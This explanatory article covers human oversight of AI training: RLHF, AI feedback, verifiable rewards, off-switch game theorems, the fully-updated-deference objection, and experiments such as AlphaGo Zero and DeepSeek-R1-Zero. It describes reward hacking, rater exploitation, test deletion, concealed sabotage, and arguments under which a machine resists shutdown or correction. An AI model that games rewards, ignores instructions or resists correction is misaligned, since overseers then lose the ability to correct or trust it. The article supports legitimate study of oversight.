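# Human oversight of AI training and the worry that human judgement will be bypassed

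## What people do in AI training, and what the worry claims

Human oversight of AI training is people's ability to learn what a training process is doing and to change or stop it. Training adjusts the numbers inside an AI model until the model behaves as its developers want. When companies first turned language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, into usable products, people did much of this work by writing sample answers, ranking the model's answers and reading through the results. Developers have since passed much of it to automatic tests and other AI models, and some call the remaining human steps a bottleneck. The worry is that developers will leave out human judgement while training still needs it.

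### From raw text to a released assistant

People have five roles in AI training: choosing the goal, supplying examples, judging outputs, checking results, and stopping a run or a release. Composer 2, a coding assistant from the software company Cursor, can illustrate each role. A programmer gives it a short request, such as finding out why a job reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded. The assistant reads files, runs commands, and returns a changed program.

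Such an assistant begins as a general language model, which a developer trains to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, including software code and synthetic text. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text already contains the right answers. Cursor started with an existing model. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), staff compared candidates on coding knowledge and on how well each predicted Cursor's own code, picked Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on a mixture that was mostly code. People choose goals throughout this process. Somebody at Cursor decided that the assistant should specialise in programming, cope with vague requests in large programs, write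 succinct code and be quick on easy jobs.

The training that follows, which shapes how the model behaves, is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote answers for this step. The step used about 13,000 requests. Composer 2 went through a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The examples no longer have to come from people the developer hires. In *Rufus-Air*, an openly published training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used nine million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers that other AI models wrote.

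Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes several attempts at a task, such as fixing a faulty program. Each attempt earns a score, called the reward, and the training software makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In the simplest version, the software weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts earn 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Judging outputs means producing these scores, which people, AI models or ordinary programs can do.

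People check results during the training run and after it. Cursor's staff watched for odd habits and found the model leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments or doing everything through the command line. They added rewards for better behaviour when they saw a need. In their experience, public tests were only a rough guide to how useful a coding model was, so they built their own test from their engineers' working sessions and scored code quality as well as correctness.

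People also decide when to halt a run, go back to an earlier saved version, or hold back a release. Chang and colleagues ran their imitation stage for 7,112 steps but carried on from the version saved at step 3,799, because scores on material outside the training data had flattened by then. A decision to release can depend on much more than such scores. In the safety report that accompanied Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some misaligned behaviours had increased, including the capability to conceal sabotage. It also reported that none had reached a level that affected its deployment assessment, a judgement that someone had to make and could have made differently.

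### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model fitted to people's judgements. Contractors rank several answers to the same request, in our example several repairs of the same fault. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 requests for this. The developers then fit a reward model r, which takes a request x and an answer y and returns a number. They usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is a curve that turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The developers choose r to make the rankings people actually gave as likely as possible. During RL, the assistant earns r(x, y) for each answer, minus a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. No person has to score these new answers, and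 the 31,000 requests that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels. They also note that the reward model reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

AI feedback, or RLAIF, keeps the procedure but has an AI model make the judgements instead of a contractor. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote down roughly ten principles. They first had a model use a principle to criticise its own answers to harmful requests, rewrite them, and learn to imitate the rewritten versions. Then they gave a model pairs of answers and asked which was better according to a principle. They mixed these AI comparisons, which concerned harm, with human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and ran RL against it. In a looser variant, an AI model grades each output directly instead of comparing pairs.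 *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes the training of an Nvidia model, gives an example from programming. Most of the repair tasks had no environment for running the code, so the developers had another model grade the repairs.

A verifiable reward comes from a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The method suits any field in which software can confirm an answer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions that can be checked against a database. For code, Chang and colleagues take the last code block in the model's response, run it in an isolated environment against at most 50 tests, and award 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. People exercise judgement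 here when they choose the problems and tests, rather than when responses are scored, and another model may write even the tests.

In practice, the labels are less clear-cut than these definitions suggest. The last stage of the Amazon recipe is called RLHF, although Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human ratings for it and used an existing open reward model. Bai and colleagues also observe that the signal in ordinary RLHF already comes from an AI model, which is trained on human judgements.

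### Feedback and oversight

A contractor who ranks two repairs supplies data. She does not need to know what reward model the developer will fit to her rankings, which habits the training will strengthen, or whether the run has gone wrong, and she could not halt the run even if she knew. An overseer can find these things out and act on them. The same person may do both jobs, but doing one does not mean doing the other.

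Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three traditions: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses become material for further training. Only in machine learning can the human be in the loop without any power over what the machine does next. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, separate an information loop, which keeps a person informed, from a control loop, in which a person's decision returns to the machine as an instruction. They accept that learning from human feedback is a real loop, since the feedback returns to the machine and improves it, but write that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". They criticise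 the use of the phrase to reassure people about finished decision systems, and advise readers to ask whether the human was involved during training or during use. The distinction between giving feedback and providing oversight applies equally within training, since a company can employ thousands of raters on a run while nobody monitors the run's overall direction.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for a human overseer: the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a risk (epistemic access), control over their own actions, which fatigue can take away, and the motivation to do the job properly. According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), epistemic access includes understanding what one's own intervention would do. This is hard to achieve when overseeing a training run, because a new reward that corrects one bad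 behaviour may cause another.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that an overseer must have the preparation and the position to monitor and step in, which excludes a person who merely rubber-stamps automated outputs. Under its definition, an overseer does not have to take part in every decision. This matters for the worry because a developer could stop collecting human ratings altogether and still oversee the run.

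The Amazon recipe comes close to such a case. In the stage that taught their model to search the web, Chang and colleagues had an AI model judge the answers and gave a small bonus for answers in the required format. The model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, and the developers noticed this and removed the bonus. They also knew the reward had a flaw they could not fix, which was that a model could run a few searches and then answer from memory anyway. They checked records of the model's attempts for this behaviour. No contractor rated anything in that stage, but people still learned what the training was doing and changed it.

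Oversight also differs in timing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) separates watching in real time, reviewing logs at intervals, and shaping the permitted actions beforehand. The principles written by Bai and colleagues are of the last kind. They call their list the only human oversight in the method. Writing it is a form of control, but it doesn't show them what effect the list has in training. They acknowledge that more AI supervision would further automate decisions and quite possibly obscure them, and they had their models write out their reasoning partly to counter this. Their stated long-term aim was to use less human supervision and make it as effective as possible.

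### Who leaves people out, and how

The worry comes in two versions. In one, developers decide people are unnecessary and take them out of training because they are slow, cost money or appear to hold back performance. Bai and colleagues, for example, wanted to change a training objective without the delay of gathering new human labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic checking as a replacement for costly human labelling. In the other version, the trained system itself gives people's corrections no weight. For example, the coding assistant is told to leave a file alone but edits it anyway, because its own estimate of what the programmer wants favours the edit. The opposite disposition is deference, which means letting a person decide when the system could act on its own estimate. A developer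 may produce a system that defers without using any raters, or one that does not defer despite keeping many people in training.

Leaving people out is not yet bypassing them. Human judgement is bypassed only if it could have changed a training decision. When a program takes over the checking of sums that any program can check, nothing is lost. There are four ways in which something may be:

- Replaced: an AI model grades the repairs that a senior engineer used to grade, and passes a security hole she would have caught.
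- Outpaced: the assistant produces more code overnight than two reviewers can read in a week, so the next round of training starts on work that nobody has looked at.
- Overruled: a tester reports that the assistant has begun to delete failing tests, and her managers release it on the planned date.
- Exploited: raters tend to approve repairs that come with a confident summary, so training makes the summaries more confident and leaves the repairs as they were.

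When human judgement is exploited, people are still reviewing outputs, so a count of raters or approvals would not reveal the problem. In the mechanism Mitchell and colleagues describe, a tired overseer approves quickly, the developer treats the approval as evidence of success, and training then favours outputs that are easy to approve. They write that the human rater "can become the exploitable part of the reward channel".

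### The worry as an argument

Set out in steps, the developers' version of the worry runs as follows.

1. Automated training improves the score without people.
2. Developers therefore remove people from training.
3. The score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal.
4. So errors in the score go uncorrected.

Training experiments bear most directly on the opening premise. A researcher can train otherwise similar models with and without human examples or human ratings, then compare the results. The choice of measure matters a great deal. A held-out benchmark, which is a test kept from the models during training, gives better evidence about the intended goal than the training score, which gives little on its own.

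The premise that developers respond by removing people is about how companies behave, so experiments on models cannot settle it. Settling it requires data from inside the laboratories on who still does what, along with case reports of particular decisions. Even the motive is open to doubt, since a developer that stops paying for ratings may have the same people check results instead.

The third premise needs mathematics as well as experiments. Verifiable rewards illustrate why, because they look least like proxies. Cai and colleagues describe an automatic checker by two error rates: a, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and b, the share of right answers it rejects. A model that truly solves a share p of its tasks then has an average score of p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. If p = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0, the score is 0.55. A rise to 0.65 could mean that the model now solves 61 per cent of the tasks.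 It could also mean that the model still solves half of them, but more of its wrong answers are of a kind the checker accepts, so a has risen to 0.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the second possibility as the only way such rewards fail. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

A related problem is over-optimisation, which means training a model so hard on a proxy that its score keeps rising while it serves the intended goal less well. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the score even on new examples, but the score no longer reflects what users want. Experiments that vary how long human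 input continues can test whether fresh judgements keep the score in line with what users want.

Besides the three premises, the conclusion requires that the people whom developers removed would have noticed the errors, and that nothing left in the process detects them instead. Tests of human judges provide evidence on the first assumption, and studies of AI agents that do alignment research provide evidence on the second. Case reports show what happened to warnings that people did give. Some would reject the conclusion for a different reason, which is that better-aligned systems will need less correction and oversight will become obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on preferences inherits the weaknesses of the people whose preferences it uses. The version of the worry in which the machine itself disregards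 human judgement also depends mainly on how much correction a system needs and whether it would accept any. The evidence on that version starts with mathematical models, which derive the conditions under which a system that pursues a goal has reason to let a person decide.

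## Mathematical models of when a machine has reason to defer to people

A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody has programmed it to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a machine instead has an incentive to let a person decide whether to switch it off if it is unsure what she wants and expects her to choose well. Most later work is about what happens when people make mistakes, or when the machine draws the wrong lesson from what they do.

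### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a machine and a person, and the machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which has a value of zero; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims only to do what is worth most to the person. She knows what the action is worth to her but cannot write down her preferences in full, so the machine assigns a probability to each value the action might have.

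Suppose a coding assistant could replace a company's old log-in code. It estimates a 60% chance that the change is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −8 because it locks customers out. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the assistant asks a programmer who never errs, she approves the change when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the average loss she prevents.

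Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the machine believes, deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. They compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The proof depends on the machine treating the person's choice as evidence. If the programmer tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, asking her would be worth 1.4, half the value of acting, and the machine would have no reason to leave the switch working.

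Real programmers fall between these cases. If the programmer gives the wrong answer with probability p, she approves a good change with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. Asking her is worth 6(1 − p) − 3.2p, or 6 − 9.2p, which exceeds 2.8 when p is below about 35%. The same calculation at other levels of confidence gives the following results.

| Machine's confidence that the change is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a faultless programmer | Error rate below which asking is better |
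|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

Only the machine's confidence changes between rows, while the programmer's skill stays the same. That change is enough to make her unnecessary by the machine's estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that is certain of the action's value has reason to defer only to someone who never errs.

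Unjustified confidence can lead a machine to act without asking. Suppose the programmer errs 10% of the time and the machine is 95% confident that its action is good. It calculates an expected value of 8.5 for asking and 9.1 for acting, so it acts. If the true probability were 60%, asking would have been worth 5.1 and acting only 2.8. The machine would have lost nearly half the available value by choosing what looked best. It would also have bypassed the programmer, who might have noticed the mistake.

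The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −8, a machine 95% confident would still do better to ask if the programmer erred less than about 34% of the time, almost the same limit as in the first row. A confident machine can therefore have good reason to defer on dangerous actions, if it has estimated the danger correctly.

Sometimes a machine ought not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is fairly clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach. To cover such cases, they model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The advantage of deferring is then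 σ²s − |μ|c, where μ is the machine's best estimate of the value, σ² is the variance around that estimate, s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The advantage grows with the machine's uncertainty and the person's responsiveness to the action's value, and shrinks when the machine's estimate is far from zero.

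Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers should make machines very unsure of themselves, using a version of the game where the machine receives a noisy report of the person's preference. The machine produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

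### People who make mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions that the machine's beliefs are bell-shaped and that human error follows a neat curve, which are mathematically convenient but often unrealistic. It shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of error, five numbers determine the machine's best move: the probability q that the action is good, its average gain G if it is good, its average loss L if it is bad, the share r of good actions that the person wrongly stops, and the share c of bad actions that she correctly stops. Asking her is better than acting when (1 − q)Lc is greater than qGr, meaning that the losses she prevents outweigh the gains she blocks.

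In the log-in example, asking the programmer is worthwhile when 3.2c exceeds 6r, where c is the share of bad changes she catches and r is the share of good ones she wrongly stops. If she approves everything, both are 0, and asking her is worth 2.8, the same as not asking. If she catches every bad change, she can wrongly stop up to 53% of the good ones and still be worth asking. Once the machine is 95% confident that a change is good, that limit falls to about 4%. As the machine's confidence rises, false alarms become the main reason not to ask a careful reviewer.

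The machine's tolerance for error can be even lower than this. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a philosophical critique of the deference theorem, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that could book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and +90, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. Her answer could be misleading because the line is noisy, or because she is lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Neth adds that any error rate above zero creates the same problem if the assistant is confident enough.

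Neth also distinguishes listening to a person from obeying them, which the original argument treats as the same thing. Free information never hurts a machine that can choose as it likes after receiving it. A machine that defers gives up that freedom because it has to do what the person decides, so it can have good reason to listen but no reason to obey. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever Alice answered.

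Some machines might not have reason to listen to people at all. The theorem about free information applies to an agent that maximises average value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Neth points out that exact revision is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would have to allow for mistakes in its revisions. Designers might also prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine can rationally avoid information because it might be misleading. Proving that a machine will defer therefore requires strong assumptions about how it reasons, though these points do not show that machines will refuse to defer.

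Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, try to make both sides of the game more realistic. They object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken person as someone who wants the opposite of what is good for her, and that the machine in that model never learns her preferences. In their version, the person first sends the machine comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. She is boundedly rational, meaning she chooses sensibly within the limits of her abilities but may pick the wrong recipe when two are almost equally good. The machine estimates her tastes from the comparisons, then serves a new recipe, keeps the old one, or lets her decide.

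They found that a machine that is certain of a boundedly rational person's tastes never has reason to defer to that person. An uncertain machine sometimes does, depending on the model's parameter values. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine received 30 imperfect comparisons and estimated the person's tastes by one of four methods. Three methods kept track of how uncertain the estimate was, and they led to similar decisions. The fourth kept only the most probable estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and the machine that used it never deferred.

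This has some bearing on how developers train assistants, because the reward models used in RLHF, in their basic form, also don't indicate how reliable their scores are. A system that chose its actions by such a score would be like the fourth machine. The comparison is loose, however, because Benavoli and colleagues count every failure to defer as disabling the off switch. A real system might fail to ask and still stop when a person told it to.

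Asking also takes people's time. When Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message, a machine without uncertainty has no reason to defer even to a faultless person, and an uncertain machine should ask only if the answer is worth more than the penalty. As the machine becomes more confident, the same person can therefore change from a sensible safeguard to a bottleneck, even if they answer just as quickly. For the log-in change, a faultless answer adds 3.2 when the machine is 60% confident and 0.4 when it is 95% confident, so a delay with a penalty of 1 is worth accepting in the first case but not in the second.

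### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In the off-switch game, the person only approves or refuses. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer exchange in which the person gives an order at every step and the machine decides whether to follow it. The paper compares a machine that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person values, then does whatever looks best on its current estimate. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as the speed, length and reliability of a piece of code. The person knows the weights, and the machine has to infer them.

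If a machine's model of a person is correct, the best machine that acts on what it infers about her preferences does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys her. It does better if she sometimes gives orders that go against her own preferences, because the obedient machine can do no better than her orders. For example, a programmer who has insisted on tested code for weeks and late one evening orders an untested version has probably made a mistake, which the inferring machine could recognize from her earlier instructions.

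The inferring machine achieves this gain only by disobeying, because the two machines do equally well whenever it follows the order. Milli and colleagues simulated the exchange with ten possible actions and ten features. As the inferring machine learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only orders to take the best available action. When people made more mistakes, its eventual gain was larger but took longer to reach, because their orders were weaker evidence of what they wanted.

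The result weakens when the machine's model of the person is wrong. If the programmer also cares about security, but security is not among the features the machine considers, her orders to use a slower and safer method will look like mistakes. The machine will then overrule her in the very cases where she knows something it does not. In the simulations, machines that lacked features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a machine that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did less harm. They made the machine more obedient, and it still eventually outperformed the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

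The machine may also misjudge how often the person errs, and how much this matters depends on its method of inference. One common method chooses the weights that make the person's past orders most probable. A machine that uses it takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, at least for the kind of random error in this model. With the method that is optimal when every assumption is correct, the machine's actions can depend on the error rate it assumes.

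Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a machine to detect that its model lacks a feature. A machine using the common method should follow almost any first order, because some set of weights will nearly always justify a single order. They therefore have the machine obey for a trial period of ten orders and check whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If the answer is often no, the machine probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. In simulation, this check improved the results of machines with missing features and did not harm the others. Milli and colleagues recommend that machines eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

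### The objection from full updating

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their game. The machine's only source of information about the goal is the person's use of the switch. If there were other sources, the machine might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, turns this possibility into a general objection. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game.

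The Arbital article describes a machine that considers three goals equally likely to be right. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers move towards the off switch, and concludes that the first goal was wrong, which leaves two at 50% each. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine scores 100 if it pursues the right goal, 0 if it pursues the wrong one, and 50 if it compromises, and that people, who know which goal is right, would score 70 by themselves. Shutting down is then worth 70, while guessing or compromising is worth only 50, so the machine should shut down even though people are less capable than it is. But it could also stay on, find out which goal is right and pursue that one, for a score close to 100.

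The objection depends on six premises:

1. The machine defers only because people's choices carry information about the goal that it lacks.
2. It can obtain this information without giving up control, by watching people or asking them.
3. Once it has the information, it can pursue the goal better than people can.
4. When further evidence is no longer worth collecting, it averages over any uncertainty that is left and behaves like a machine with a fixed goal.
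5. The rule by which it turns evidence into a goal is flawed, so it arrives at something other than the intended goal.
6. A sufficiently capable machine can foresee all of this.

If the first five premises hold, the machine will eventually have reason to resist both shutdown and any attempt to repair its learning rule. If the sixth holds too, it has that reason from the beginning. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the fifth premise with a machine whose flawed rule makes it fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about the colour and people know the answer, but once they have told it, it no longer needs them.

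The Arbital article argues that designing a machine to believe it cannot learn the goal from people's behaviour would not block the second premise. The machine has reason to shut down only if it expects people to pursue whichever goal is right, and if it expects that, it can learn the goal by watching what they do. If no observation could reveal the right goal, the machine would average over the possibilities and again act on a fixed goal. A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* likewise accepts that uncertainty about the goal matters only while there is information left to gain.

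Most replies concern the fifth premise. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell objects that the paperclip machine is certain of something absurd, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people want. He argues that a machine that starts with a broad range of possibilities would narrow them down gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule anyone can now state would leave the machine, at that point, with a goal far from human values.

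A related reply is that the machine's resistance to shutdown might not harm people. If its initial range of possibilities includes what people really want, and its beliefs are accurate, then it is probably right when it judges that shutdown would be bad for them, and its resistance serves them. On this view, the objection combines two problems that any alignment method faces. Designers must choose a sound starting point, and they must keep the machine's beliefs accurate even though training may favour systems that act effectively over systems that believe what is true. Russell argues that even a machine whose goal was 0.1% off would give people far more of what they want than they could get unaided. Astral Codex Ten replies that such a machine would still resist shutdown. Both claims can be true, since people could get more of what they want and still lose control of the machine.

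Russell also questions the step in which the machine stays on to learn. In the terms of the off-switch game, "keep observing" is itself an action the machine can propose. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object. If it might do harm, for instance by using up scarce resources, the machine cannot be sure that people would allow it, so the original argument for asking applies again. This reasoning works for a machine that is still uncertain in the right way, but not for one whose flawed rule has already led it to misjudge which harms people care about.

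A more modest defence accepts that deference will end but relies on it lasting a long time. If machines remain uncertain for many years, researchers may improve their models of human values quickly enough to keep the current best version acceptable. A developer with a good learning rule could also run it first in a system with no power to act, and examine what the system had learned before handing over any control. Others consider it unreasonable to demand that a rational learner accept corrections for ever, even when it has good evidence that they are mistaken.

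According to Astral Codex Ten, the central disagreement is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The off-switch game theorem cannot settle this because it takes the machine's beliefs as given. Neth makes a similar point. Researchers turned to uncertainty about the goal because they did not know how to write down the right one. But once misleading answers are possible, whether the machine defers depends on its initial probabilities, which are presumably just as hard to write down.

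The objection therefore does not refute the theorem, but it makes the theorem less useful to a developer. Uncertainty gives a machine reason to accept correction of errors that its learning rule can represent, such as the wrong colour, but not of errors in the rule itself. People who oversee training need to be able to change the rule, since they wrote it themselves and may have got it wrong. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes what would be needed instead, a machine that allows for the possibility that its own formula for learning from people is wrong, in some sense that goes beyond averaging over one more probability. Nobody has a formal version of this. The article on fully updated deference suggests that a puzzle called Death in Damascus may offer a starting point. In it, Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong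 one.

### From the models to trained systems

These models cover only simple situations. The off-switch game involves one person and one decision. Benavoli and colleagues leave repeated exchanges to future work, and they assume that both players know the machine's initial beliefs, which they think is unlikely in practice. Milli and colleagues allow many rounds, but in most of their analysis no round affects the next, so one bad choice cannot do lasting damage. This leaves out irreversible errors, the case in which people would most want a machine to ask first.

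A larger gap separates these mathematical models from today's language models. Every machine in this section holds explicit probabilities about what people want and picks the action with the highest expected value. Neth grants this assumption for the sake of argument but notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Astral Codex Ten adds that the way developers train these systems leaves no natural place to insert uncertainty about the goal. Russell answers that the difficulty applies to systems built purely on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program directly, as the game-playing program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure.

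The theorems cannot yet predict whether a particular coding assistant will accept correction. It may do so because training rewarded that behaviour, without estimating what a person's answer is worth. For the same reason, incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions do not show that the agents had calculated that asking was a waste of time.

The arithmetic applies more directly to developers, who actually make such trade-offs. A company deciding whether to pay for human review of a training run must weigh its trust in the automatic score, how often reviewers err, how long they take, and how bad an unnoticed fault would be. As its trust in the score grows, review will look less worthwhile, whether or not that trust is justified. The models show how these quantities combine, but the values have to come from experiments.

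## Experiments that removed human examples or human ratings from training

Researchers have measured how much human examples and ratings add to training by leaving them out. In a few experiments, the system did better without them, which is the strongest evidence that human reasoning can hold training back.

### Go, and the argument that grew out of it

The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind introduced in 2017. An earlier version had learned from the moves of human experts before practising against itself. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and started by playing at random. At each turn it used a neural network to help it search ahead for a good move, and DeepMind trained the network to predict both the move the search had chosen and the eventual winner. As the network improved, the search found better moves for it to learn from. According to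 Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), the program took three days to invent strategies that human players had never discovered. It later won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a human champion.

DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate expert moves. That network was better at predicting what a professional would play, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day. The comparison is close to a controlled test of training with and without human examples.

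Go suits such an experiment unusually well, though. Its rules determine who has won, so the training score and the intended goal are the same. A company building a coding assistant has no such rule for deciding whether code is useful.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from cases like this one that general methods that make use of computing power have proved the most effective by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. He says researchers keep building in human knowledge because it helps during a single project, when the available computing power is roughly fixed. Over a longer period, computing power becomes far cheaper and the general methods perform better. The essay is about how to design learning systems and does not discuss who should check what they have learned.

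Sutton returned to the subject with David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo work, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They write that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). People can still supply rewards in their scheme, for instance by reporting whether a cake tasted good, but Silver and Sutton object to raters judging an action before anyone has seen its consequences.

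### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The essay appeared three months after an experiment that seemed to support it. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL directly to a general language model, without first training it to imitate good answers. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They released a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version that September.

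The model writes a group of attempts at each question, each with reasoning and a final answer. In a smaller version of the experiment, one training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. A program determines the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems, or by running code against tests. The model also earns a reward for placing its reasoning between two markers, but no part of the reward depends on whether the reasoning makes sense.

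DeepSeek's training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Counting only the reward for accuracy, each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 if 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and about +3.9 if only one is. A rare solution to a hard problem therefore has a large effect on the model, whether or not a person would have solved the problem that way.

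Guo and colleagues used no reward model at this stage because they had found that RL on this scale may exploit one. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have required more computing power and complicated the process.

During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the preprint, or 77.9% according to the revised version. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question gave a score of 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after about 8,000 steps. Nobody had trained the model on examples of an author stopping to reconsider. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature,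 told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that it was premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside such models.

The preprint's main reason for skipping human demonstrations was that they take a long time to gather. In the revised version, Guo and colleagues make the bolder claim that imitation can stop a model from finding good ways to reason. They argue that the answers people write often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them, so a model that copies the answers does not learn those steps.

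The experiment still drew on human reasoning. The starting model had learned from web pages and books containing a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues say this material enabled it to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

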